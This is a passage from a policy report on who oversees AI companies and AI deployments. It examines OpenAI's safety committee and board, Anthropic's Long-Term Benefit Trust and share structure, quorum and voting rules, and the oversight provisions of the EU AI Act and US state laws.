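A company's directors choose its chief executive and supervise management. A director with no other job at the company is not an employee or officer, and so narrowly meets this report's definition of a civilian member. But directors are legally responsible for the company's major decisions, so in Bovens's terms they belong partly to the actor and partly to the forum that judges it. Anthropic's trustees are more clearly civilians, since they elect directors but don't sit on the board. Neither company appears to reserve a seat for a lay member, such as someone whose job AI threatens.

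Directors answer mostly to whoever can remove them. When Anthropic described its trust in 2023, it pointed out that only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors in an ordinary company. This pushes directors to put financial returns first. OpenAI and Anthropic are now public benefit corporations, which must balance those returns against a stated mission and the interests of people they affect. That legal form lets directors consider the public but does not make them answer to it, so both companies also changed who elects their directors.

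### Six directors and four votes

Both companies are incorporated in Delaware. Section 141 of the state's General Corporation Law sets the quorum, by default, at a majority of the total number of directors, and a majority of those present decides. A corporation can raise either threshold in its own rules, or lower the quorum within limits.

In November 2023, a nonprofit board of six controlled OpenAI. Three members were employees: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were outsiders. Under the default rule, four directors made a quorum, and if only four attended, three could pass a motion. The outsiders therefore could not hold a valid meeting alone, and if all six directors attended, they could only tie. They dismissed Altman with Sutskever's help.

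On November 17 those four, a majority of the six-member board, voted to remove Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Investors had no vote. An independent review later found that the board had acted within its discretion. The review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

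Altman returned four days later, after more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Other investors also pressed for his return. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

With Altman and Brockman gone, the three outsiders held three of the four remaining seats, so no voting rule forced the directors to back down. But much of an AI company's value lies in its staff's skills, and the directors risked keeping legal control of a company that had lost most of its researchers. The employees' threat to leave was more effective than the resignations of Axon's advisers because OpenAI could not operate without its staff.

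The episode is only indirect evidence about how safety oversight would fare. The directors were not trying to stop a model, and they gave staff very little explanation. Employees might more readily tolerate a committee that delayed one release for stated reasons than a board that dismissed their chief executive without warning. But a long delay could threaten the value of their shares.

### The terms agreed with two attorneys general

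In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the equity but can appoint and remove every director of the company.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, had spent a year reviewing the plan. They agreed not to block it after OpenAI made a series of commitments, several of which concern the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee:

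- The committee can require changes to safety measures and can halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. The chair can attend the company's board meetings as an observer and see the safety information its directors receive.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and not returns to stockholders.

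OpenAI set up the committee in 2024, before these terms were agreed, with Altman as a member. He left that September, when its role grew from making recommendations to supervising safety evaluations and delaying launches, according to Fortune (2024). The Decoder wrote at the time that the committee held the power to delay "along with the full board", which left it unclear whether the committee could act alone. California's memorandum explicitly gives the committee this power. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, said the agreements largely confirmed powers it already had.

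The main change may therefore be in who can hold OpenAI to its promises. Unlike Axon, OpenAI made its commitments to two attorneys general who supervise the Foundation, so breaking its promises would carry a legal risk. But the attorneys general have many other duties and depend largely on OpenAI to tell them how the committee is working.

### How the committee could stop a release

The committee had four members in November 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, joined in September 2026. If nobody else has joined or left, it has five members:

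| Member | Background | Seat on the company's board |
|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter, chair | Machine learning researcher | Observer only |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher and US government adviser | Observer only |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Yes |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired general and former head of US Cyber Command | Yes |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Yes |

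All five appear to be civilian members, although Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He also advises the federal centre that evaluates frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation says that in that job he will stay out of all model evaluations and anything else to do with OpenAI.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a quorum or voting rule for the committee. Under Delaware's default for board committees, three of the five members would make a quorum, and two votes could then halt a release. If all five attended, halting a release would take three votes, so Kolter and Christiano would need support from at least one person who also helps run the company. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law at UCLA, thought the final terms protected the mission better than earlier proposals. But she worried about the overlap between the two boards, telling Stokel-Walker that "it's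 hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, an internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough. The committee can step in, but a model does not have to wait for its approval, so the release would go ahead by default if the vote were tied or the committee lacked a quorum. If each of the five members attended independently with probability 0.7, as in the earlier examples, the committee would lack a quorum about one time in six. Five people who can meet by video would surely do better than that, but a release planned at short notice could still leave too few members available.

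The public does not know whether the committee has ever used its power. Kolter told the Associated Press that it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", which sounds weaker than the authority in the memorandum. According to Fortune, he declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. The committee may never have objected to anything, or it may regularly obtain delays or changes before a launch date is public.

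### Anthropic's special shares

Anthropic separates control from ownership by issuing several kinds of stock. It went public in November 2026, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed for investors the month before, sets out who can vote on what:

| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
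| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| A | Public and other investors | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote |

Anthropic's Class T, F and E shares carry no right to profits, so the Trust, which can elect four of the seven directors, gains nothing when the share price rises. Trustees may not own Anthropic stock either. The founders have enough votes to choose the other three directors, so outside investors cannot elect any director against the founders' wishes.

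*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who helped to design the arrangement, explains that the Trust's power was to grow in stages. At first, the Trust could elect only a minority of the board. Anthropic expected it to leave everyday commercial decisions alone and concentrate on extreme risks. For example, it might make sure that managers had reason to test a model for catastrophic dangers instead of rushing to launch it first.

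### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, an arrangement that Schuett and colleagues favour. But the company has kept some influence. When the Trust added a member in January 2026, Anthropic said that trustees select new colleagues "in consultation with Anthropic". Because terms are short, a trustee who falls out with the others may also lose the seat within a year.

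As of October 2026, the trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. The fifth seat was vacant (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Only Shah remains from the original five.

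The vacancy arose in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the Trust after about seven months to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Anthropic announced that he had given up his seat to take the job, so he did not hold both roles at once. Trustees own no shares in the company, but those who see a senior job there as a possible next step still have a financial reason not to antagonise its managers. A rule barring trustees from working for Anthropic for a few years after they leave would weaken that incentive.

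In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The Trust's membership supports this conclusion. The first trustees included Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's committee, but none of the four serving in October 2026 made their name in AI safety. Anthropic responds that it wants expertise from many fields. Anthropic (2026) presented Bernanke as someone who could help it anticipate how AI affects workers and economies. That is a sensible reason to appoint an economist, but trustees who must judge whether a model is dangerous would still need technical advice from someone other than the company's staff.

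### A majority that one vacancy removed

The Trust was slow to use its main power, which is to elect directors. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, AI Lab Watch's analysis of the company's 2024 charter, predicted that the Trust would have the right to elect three of the then five directors by November 2024. The Trust's appointees became a majority only in 2026, when Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had joined the board.

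The majority did not last long. Jay Kreps, another of the Trust's directors, resigned in May, and by early October the Trust had not replaced him, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. That left six directors:

- elected by the Trust: Vas Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official
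- elected by stockholders: Dario Amodei, the chief executive, Daniela Amodei, the president, and Yasmin Razavi, who held the investors' seat

Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so he would have decided if the board had split three against three over whether to release a model. The Trust's three directors could not have held a valid meeting on their own, because under Delaware's default rule a seven-seat board needs four directors for a quorum. With a fourth director, they could hold a valid meeting and win the vote.

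A mayor or president controlled the appointments when seats were vacant at Oakland's commission and PCLOB. Here the Trust had the right to fill the seat itself, but left it empty for months while the company prepared one of the largest stock offerings in history. The Trust may have been looking for an unusually good candidate. But Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that the charter proposed for the public company requires additional approval for one of the Trust's seats. If the Trust could not get that approval, it would again have three directors out of six.

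Because the Trust alone elects most of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. The Trust's control was meant to make the board more independent of investors, but it has also let an executive take part in nominations, which Nasdaq usually leaves to independent directors.

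### Who can change the Trust or enforce its terms

In 2023, Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and said it was "not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate". It therefore included "failsafe" provisions, which let stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agrees. The required share rises as the Trust's power grows, because Anthropic expected that by then it would have learned more and the stakes would be higher.

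According to AI Lab Watch, the 2024 charter required a set level of stockholder support and the votes of at least 75% of the board to change the provisions on the Trust. On a board of five, that meant four votes, so once the Trust had elected three directors, at least two of them would have had to agree to weaken it. By October 2026, loops could find nothing in the charter that let stockholders override the Trust without its consent, and inferred that this override must be in the separate trust agreement. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together.

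If he is right, the Trust is better protected against investors than against the people who run Anthropic. Investors who want faster growth cannot outvote the founders, but the founders and employees, whose decisions the Trust is supposed to check, could remove that check. Staff can quickly unite behind a chief executive, as they did at OpenAI in 2023. The company's case for trusting them is that the founders are, in the words of its filing, "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". There is also a practical argument for a failsafe, because without one nobody could stop a small group that chooses its own successors from misusing its power.

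Outsiders have little chance of enforcing the Trust's terms in court. Sharma reports that to sue, investors must hold at least 10% of the voting power, excluding the founders' special share and any shares that trustees own. They must have held it for a year beforehand and must keep it throughout the lawsuit. At the $1.5 trillion valuation Reuters expected for Anthropic, a tenth of the stock would cost about $150 billion. A tenth of the votes would cost less, since Class N shares carry none, but still more than almost any investor could afford alone. The trustees, the company and the founders have separate rights to enforce the agreement. Members of the public have no such right, whereas anyone can ask a court to enforce Oakland's surveillance law.

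### Who decides on a release at Anthropic

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The Trust does not normally decide whether a model is safe to release. A safety and risk committee of the board helps with oversight. In October 2026 its members were Narasimhan and Liddell. If Delaware's default rule applies, this two-member committee can act only when both attend and agree.

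Anthropic does need the Trust's approval in one situation. The company might argue that a risky model adds relatively little danger because other companies' systems already pose similar risks. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on that argument, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the risk report, so the company may not go ahead while the trustees are undecided. OpenAI's committee has a broader power but must act to use it. The weakness of Anthropic's rule is that the company can revise it, because it is part of a company policy.

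Sources differ on how much else the Trust can block. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the Trust can stop important company decisions. According to loops, the charter gives the Trust a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees would then have to persuade the directors to object. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

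A formal right to delay a model may also be hard to use if the company cannot afford the delay. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand and had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. Sharma suggests that before approving any launch, directors ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay, including which bills would continue and which customers the company would let down. He would also require a written record, made before the release, of who overrode a safety objection and why. Both steps are inexpensive and would help a board resist the argument that it is too late to stop.

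### What outsiders cannot check

Until late October 2026, critics' main complaint about Anthropic was secrecy. The Journal called the Trust opaque because the company had not disclosed its terms, and loops argued that the public had an interest in knowing who controls increasingly capable models. Anthropic then filed the trust agreement with its S-1, which answered much of this criticism. The filing came more than three years after the company announced the Trust, and at a time when investors also wanted to see the terms. loops had also asked for a voting agreement that might bind the Trust in its choice of directors. Such agreements usually end when a company goes public, so this one may no longer matter.

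The Trust's rules have been published, but there is no public record of it removing a director, refusing to approve a risk report or opposing the founders on anything important. The trustees may have changed the company's plans in private, or they may never have disagreed with management. Anthropic declined to comment when Reuters reported on its governance. Its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which it plans to publish every year, closes with a commentary from the Trust. Because Anthropic publishes the report itself, readers cannot tell whether the trustees would feel free to criticise the company there.

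OpenAI's committee is harder to assess because its proceedings are confidential, including how often it meets, who attends, how members vote and what they ask the company to change. Aprill said it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when the law requires it to publish so little. Some of the secrecy is justified, since a safety review can describe how to misuse a model or reveal an unreleased product. But publishing attendance, vote totals and the number of releases the committee delayed would reveal neither, and Oakland's volunteer commissioners already publish their attendance and votes after each meeting.

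## What AI laws and standards require, and why they seldom specify a committee

No AI law required OpenAI to set up its safety committee or Anthropic to set up its Trust. AI laws and standards require organisations to assess risks, keep records and put competent people in charge of their systems, but seldom to set up a committee that includes outsiders. When legislators have specified such a committee, it usually advises the government that regulates AI rather than the organisations that use it.

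### Individual overseers in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. Its strictest duties for deployers concern "high-risk" systems, which include many that police forces, employers and welfare offices use. The Act requires human oversight of these systems but assigns this oversight to individuals.

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. The overseers can all be the deployer's own employees. The same article lets the deployer decide how to organise its own resources for oversight, so a police force may set up a committee but doesn't have to.

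Article 14 sets a minimum number of people in one case. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or another physical feature, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly confirm only one in a hundred. The benefit is probably smaller in practice, because a close resemblance or a blurred image can mislead both. EU or national law can also exempt police, border and immigration authorities from this rule on the grounds that it is disproportionate. This could remove the second check in policing, where a false match can lead to an arrest.

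Article 26 does require an outside decision for some police searches. To look for a particular suspect or convicted person in recorded footage with a high-risk identification system, police must request authorisation from a court or an administrative authority within 48 hours at the latest. They don't need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect. If the authority refuses, police must stop at once and delete the data. Its decision is binding, which gives it more power in this respect than Oakland's privacy commission. But it rules on one search at a time, whereas the Oakland commission considers whether the police should have the technology at all. An administrative authority could presumably be a committee, although the article does not require it to have more than one member.

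The Act comes closest to that broader question in *Article 27*, which requires some deployers to assess, before first using a system, how it could affect people's fundamental rights. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for certain credit and insurance decisions. They must describe who the system is likely to affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including its arrangements for "internal governance" and complaints. They must then send the results to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act.

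Amsterdam would have had to make such an assessment for a welfare model like Smart Check, but it would not have had to show the model to its Participation Council. An explanatory recital in the Act suggests that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate, but Article 27 does not oblige them to consult anyone. A national regulator that receives the assessment may notice a serious problem, though it will also receive many other assessments and may never meet a benefit recipient.

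These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as policing, employment and welfare, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review. Public authorities that use older high-risk systems have until August 2030 to comply. Legislators postponed the duties mainly because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

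The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. They made Article 27 slightly easier to comply with by letting deployers reuse parts of their data protection assessments. They also kept a plan for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps enforce the Act, to provide a questionnaire. Legislators reopened the Act two years after adopting it and again did not require deployers to have a committee.

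### The committees that advise EU institutions

EU legislators were willing to specify committees for their own use. The Act creates three bodies to advise the Commission, the member states or both:

| | AI Board | Advisory forum | Scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | One representative per member state | 174 appointed in 2026 | Up to 60 experts |
| Who chooses them | National governments | The Commission | The Commission |
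| Term | Three years, renewable once | Two years, four at most | Two years, renewable |
| Votes needed | Majority of all members | Left to the forum's own rules | Majority of all members for an alert, one third for an information request |
| Quorum in the legislation | None | None | None |

The European AI Board brings together officials from the 27 member states. Under the European Commission's *Article 65*, two-thirds of them must agree on its rules of procedure, which must include voting arrangements. The Board's *Rules of Procedure of the European Artificial Intelligence Board* (2024) give each state one vote and require a simple majority of the members to pass a proposal. Fourteen states must therefore vote in favour however many attend, which gives some of the protection of a quorum without setting one. If only 18 attend, for example, more than three-quarters of them must support the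 proposal.

Two other rules in the same document weaken that protection. The chair can declare that the Board has agreed by consensus unless a member objects, and the rules set no minimum attendance. The Board can also vote in writing, in which case a state that misses the deadline counts as agreeing. If nobody abstains, at least 14 states must object to defeat a written proposal, and they may have as little as five working days. A majority of members can stop the written vote and ask for a meeting instead. The Board's advice isn't binding, so a hasty vote does limited harm. But a committee that copied the written-vote rule for decisions about police technology could approve a system that most of its members had not read about.

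The scientific panel is closer to an independent oversight committee. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out its rules. Members may not work for an AI developer, or have a contract with one, in a way that could affect their independence. They must publish their interests. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and none of these countries may have more than three members. The Commission can dismiss members who break the rules on independence or confidentiality, and it keeps a reserve list of qualified candidates to replace them. Such a list could help Oakland, which has struggled to fill seats on its commission.

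The panel's main power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform many kinds of task. For example, it could warn that a model poses a specific risk across the EU. An alert needs the votes of a majority of all members, or 31 if the panel has 60. The Commission justified this threshold by citing the possible consequences for the developer. A request for information about a model needs the support of only one third of members. It is sensible to make investigating a model easier than issuing an alert about it, but few of the other committees in this report do so.

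The panel has no power over the developer. The AI Office has two weeks to consider an alert and can close it without taking action. It can also refuse a request for information that it considers unnecessary or disproportionate. Members are paid for tasks the AI Office gives them, but the regulation does not provide payment for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. The panel's rules of procedure must cover voting "through silence procedure", so the panel could reach 31 votes much more easily by counting silence as agreement.

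### An advisory forum that arrived late

The advisory forum is the body with the clearest place for civil society. The European Commission's *Article 67* requires the forum's membership to balance commercial and non-commercial interests. But all members must have recognised expertise in AI, so a benefit recipient or a resident of a heavily policed area could not join on personal experience alone. Under Article 67, the forum may give opinions when the Board or the Commission asks for them. The Commission must also consult the forum when preparing requests for technical standards, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026).

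The EU's rules on these advisory bodies began to apply in August 2025, a date that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68* gives for the scientific panel. The Commission did not appoint the panel and the forum until June 1, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). By then EU institutions had mostly finished negotiating the amendments to the Act. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, complained in its statement *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* that the Commission had instead discussed the changes in "Reality Checks" with a small group drawn mostly from industry. Thirty-five organisations and researchers urged the AI Office to set up the forum.

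The Commission could continue its work without the forum, so it faced little pressure to appoint its members quickly. Oakland's 90-day default has the same weakness, although the city must give the commission a chance to respond.

*Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), by ECNL, a civil society group with a seat on the forum, reports that 36 of the forum's 174 members, about a fifth, come from registered non-profits. Academics and public bodies are also non-commercial, so this low share doesn't by itself show that companies dominate. In July the forum still had no co-chairs or rules of procedure. The European Commission says the members will vote on the rules. These matter a great deal in a forum this large. A quorum of half the members would require 87 people, and if smaller subgroups do most of the drafting, a balanced membership overall will not ensure that each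 subgroup is balanced.

### Standards and American rules

Organisations outside the EU often follow voluntary standards. The best known in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It recommends that organisations make senior executives responsible for decisions about AI risk, draw on people with varied backgrounds, and collect feedback from outside the team that built or deployed the system. It also recommends involving independent assessors or internal experts who did not develop the system. An oversight committee could do several of these things, but the framework does not require one, and a company could instead use surveys, consultants and an internal reviewer.

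ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, is more formal because outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets it. Top management must assign responsibility for AI, and the organisation must assess how its systems could affect individuals and society. The organisation can choose whether one manager or a committee does this work. Auditors examine its procedures, so it can be certified even if nobody representing the public has questioned its decisions.

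In April 2025 the White House budget office directed large US federal agencies, in memorandum M-25-21, to convene AI governance boards chaired by a deputy secretary or an official of similar rank. The members are officials from areas such as information technology, data and budgeting. In this report's terms, such a board is an internal review team with senior members. It may be good at stopping a badly planned project, since its members control money and staff. But it has no civilian members, and its chair helps run the agency whose decisions it reviews.

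Texas created an outside body, the Texas Artificial Intelligence Council, in the same year through its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. The governor appoints three of its seven members, and the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the state House appoint two each. Members need expertise in a relevant field, such as AI, data privacy, ethics or public policy. The council can study how state agencies use AI and recommend changes, but the law forbids it to issue binding rules or override an agency.

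If a statute doesn't set a quorum for a committee, a general law can supply one. In Texas, as in New York, the general rule is a majority of the seats fixed by statute, so four members of the council would normally have to attend. Drafters may therefore omit quorum rules because other laws cover them. But no general rule reserves a seat for a lay member or an outsider when the committee's own statute does not.

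### The board California dropped

California came close to creating a board with a more detailed membership. Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have made developers of the largest AI models take steps to prevent catastrophic harm. It also proposed a Board of Frontier Models with nine members. The governor would have appointed five, subject to confirmation by the state Senate:

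- a member of the open-source community, which shares software for others to use and modify
- a member of the AI industry
- an expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- an expert in AI safety
- an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure

Legislative leaders would have chosen the other four. The board would have approved regulations, including updates to the law's definition of covered models, but it would not have voted on individual releases. The list did not include a lay member. Like Oakland's ordinance, the bill treated the board mainly as a way to bring together different kinds of expertise.

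Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, mainly because it covered models based on their size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security. He did not base the veto on the board's membership, so the bill's failure is weak evidence that the board itself was unacceptable.

The next year Newsom signed a narrower law, Senate Bill 53. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including their internal governance practices, and must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. The law protects employees who report dangers. It does not revive the Board of Frontier Models or require developers to have their own committees.

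The same law does specify who sits on another body, the 14-member consortium it creates to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The consortium has seats for academics, labour organisations, public interest advocates and technical experts. California's legislators were therefore willing to set the membership of a body planning a project the state might fund, but they left private developers to arrange their own safety oversight.

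### Differences in size, and the picture of a single overseer

None of these texts explains why it does not require deployers to have an outside committee, so the possible reasons come partly from what drafters wrote about other duties and partly from inference.

Organisations that use AI differ in size, and a committee that suits a national tax authority could be excessive for a village school. In the 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council wrote that developers' quality management should be "proportionate to the size of the provider's organisation", and relaxed a duty to train staff partly because it burdened smaller companies. They also dropped plans for a compulsory monitoring template so that developers could adapt monitoring to their own organisation. The drafters evidently value flexibility, but they do not mention committees in any of these passages.

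A law can deal with differences in size in other ways. US research rules require every IRB to have at least five members and let small institutions use an outside board. Senate Bill 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Legislators could similarly require a committee only for large public deployers, or let several towns share one. Differences in size are a good reason to avoid a universal rule, but they don't explain why there is no rule for a big city's police force.

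Another possible reason is that drafters imagine oversight as a person watching a screen. The wording of Article 14 strongly supports this reading. It covers interpreting the system's output, not trusting it too much and pressing a "stop" button. One trained person can do all of this, but a committee that meets once a month cannot. If a system wrongly flags a welfare applicant, someone must be able to correct the mistake before the next meeting.

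But this picture does not explain Article 27. A deployer assessing whether a system threatens fundamental rights has time to consult, and it must consider the system as a whole. Amsterdam's Participation Council raised this kind of question about Smart Check. The drafters required deployers to answer such questions but let them do so alone. The text of Article 14 is direct evidence of how the drafters pictured daily oversight, but the idea that the same picture shaped the rest of the Act is only an inference.

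### Legal limits and company resistance

The law also restricts how much public power a legislature can give to outsiders. In 1936 the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set binding wages and hours for others in the industry. The EU's Court of Justice has limited the delegation of discretionary powers to outside bodies since the 1950s. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress has less freedom to protect the members of a federal body from dismissal if that body exercises executive power. A cautious drafter might therefore keep an AI committee advisory, as Texas did, or not create one.

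These limits mostly concern binding power, so they would not stop a law from requiring a police force to consult a committee, publish its advice and explain any disagreement. Oakland's ordinance requires much of this and leaves the decision to elected politicians. IRBs go further, since even a private board can refuse to approve a study. The legal explanation is therefore plausible for a committee with a veto over a federal agency but weak for an advisory committee in a city. It is also an inference, because the AI texts do not cite these limits as a reason for omitting committees.

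There is more direct evidence of company resistance, which Schuett and colleagues expected. Several large AI companies opposed Senate Bill 1047, and EDRi's complaint suggests that industry had better access than civil society while the EU was revising its Act. Companies have an interest in avoiding an outside body that could delay a product.

Yet company resistance does not neatly explain the history of Senate Bill 1047. In July 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to remove a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division. The amendments that followed made concessions to industry and removed the division, but they kept the Board of Frontier Models and enlarged it from five members to nine. Company resistance also cannot easily explain why rules for public deployers omit outside committees. M-25-21 governs federal agencies, which have their own reasons to prefer internal boards, such as speed,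 secrecy and control. Perhaps organisations of all kinds resist outside review, and companies are better at lobbying against it.

### Thin evidence and scarce members

Drafters who wanted to specify a committee would find little research to guide them. Tumilty and colleagues found little even on research ethics boards, which have a much longer record than AI committees. A legislator could reasonably hesitate to require, for example, nine members, two of them lay, when no one can show that a committee of nine works better than a committee of seven.

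Legislators in other fields seldom wait for such evidence, however. The IRB rules set a minimum of five members without it. The European Commission capped its scientific panel at 60 members and promised to evaluate that number in light of experience, which is a practical way to set a rule under uncertainty. A lack of evidence can also perpetuate itself, because researchers cannot compare committees that nobody has created. The lack is well documented, but no drafter has publicly given it as the reason for leaving committees out, so its influence on these texts remains an inference.

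A shortage of qualified people could be a bigger practical obstacle. The EU easily filled its own bodies, receiving more than 700 applications for the advisory forum's 174 seats and appointing a full panel of 60 experts, but those positions are prestigious and few. If 1,000 public bodies each needed a committee of five, they would have to find 5,000 members, about seven times the number who applied to the forum. Many would be asking people to review a local authority's software in the evenings for no pay. The vacancies in Oakland and Berkeley suggest that recruiting them would be hard.

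The shortage is less severe for lay members, who need no technical qualifications. It also depends on how many committees a law requires. If every ten of the 1,000 public bodies shared a committee, they would need 500 members instead of 5,000. The AI Act's drafters did not discuss any such calculation, so it is also an inference that laws seldom specify committees because members are scarce. The EU's own recruitment is evidence against the simplest version of that explanation.

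Hospitals illustrate how unevenly deployers can review AI when the law leaves the method to them. In *Health Affairs* in 2025, Paige Nong and colleagues reported that about 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own data, and only 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals with stronger finances were more likely to run such tests. A compulsory committee might prompt other hospitals to request tests, but it would not supply the analysts to run them. Shared technical staff could help a poor hospital more than a committee would.

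### The case for leaving the form open

Lawmakers and standards bodies have good reasons not to prescribe one kind of committee. A police force considering face recognition may need human rights lawyers and residents of the areas it patrols, whereas a hospital considering diagnostic software needs doctors, statisticians and patients. Some deployers already have bodies they could use. Amsterdam turned to a council that existed under welfare law, and Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers' representatives before using a high-risk system at work. A new committee could duplicate or weaken these bodies.

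A rigid rule can also produce committees that exist mainly on paper, like the fictitious IRB that GAO registered. If the EU required every deployer to report a committee of five, many would probably appoint five of their own staff and file the minutes. The public might then trust a system more even though nobody independent had reviewed it.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a journal article, argues that Article 27 of the EU Act is a minimum standard and that member states may demand stricter scrutiny before a public body uses a high-risk system. The duties on developers, however, are the same throughout the EU so that companies can sell their products in every member state. If the article is right, the Netherlands could require cities to consult benefit recipients while another country tried an expert panel, and researchers could compare the results.

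The weakness of this argument is that an open rule lets a deployer choose no outside review, which is the cheapest option. A law could let deployers design their own arrangements and still make them disclose who, if anyone, reviewed a system, whether the reviewers were independent, what they advised and how the deployer responded. The AI Office could start without new legislation by including these questions in its questionnaire for Article 27. The answers would go to the regulator and not to the public, but the regulator could at least see which deployers had consulted nobody.
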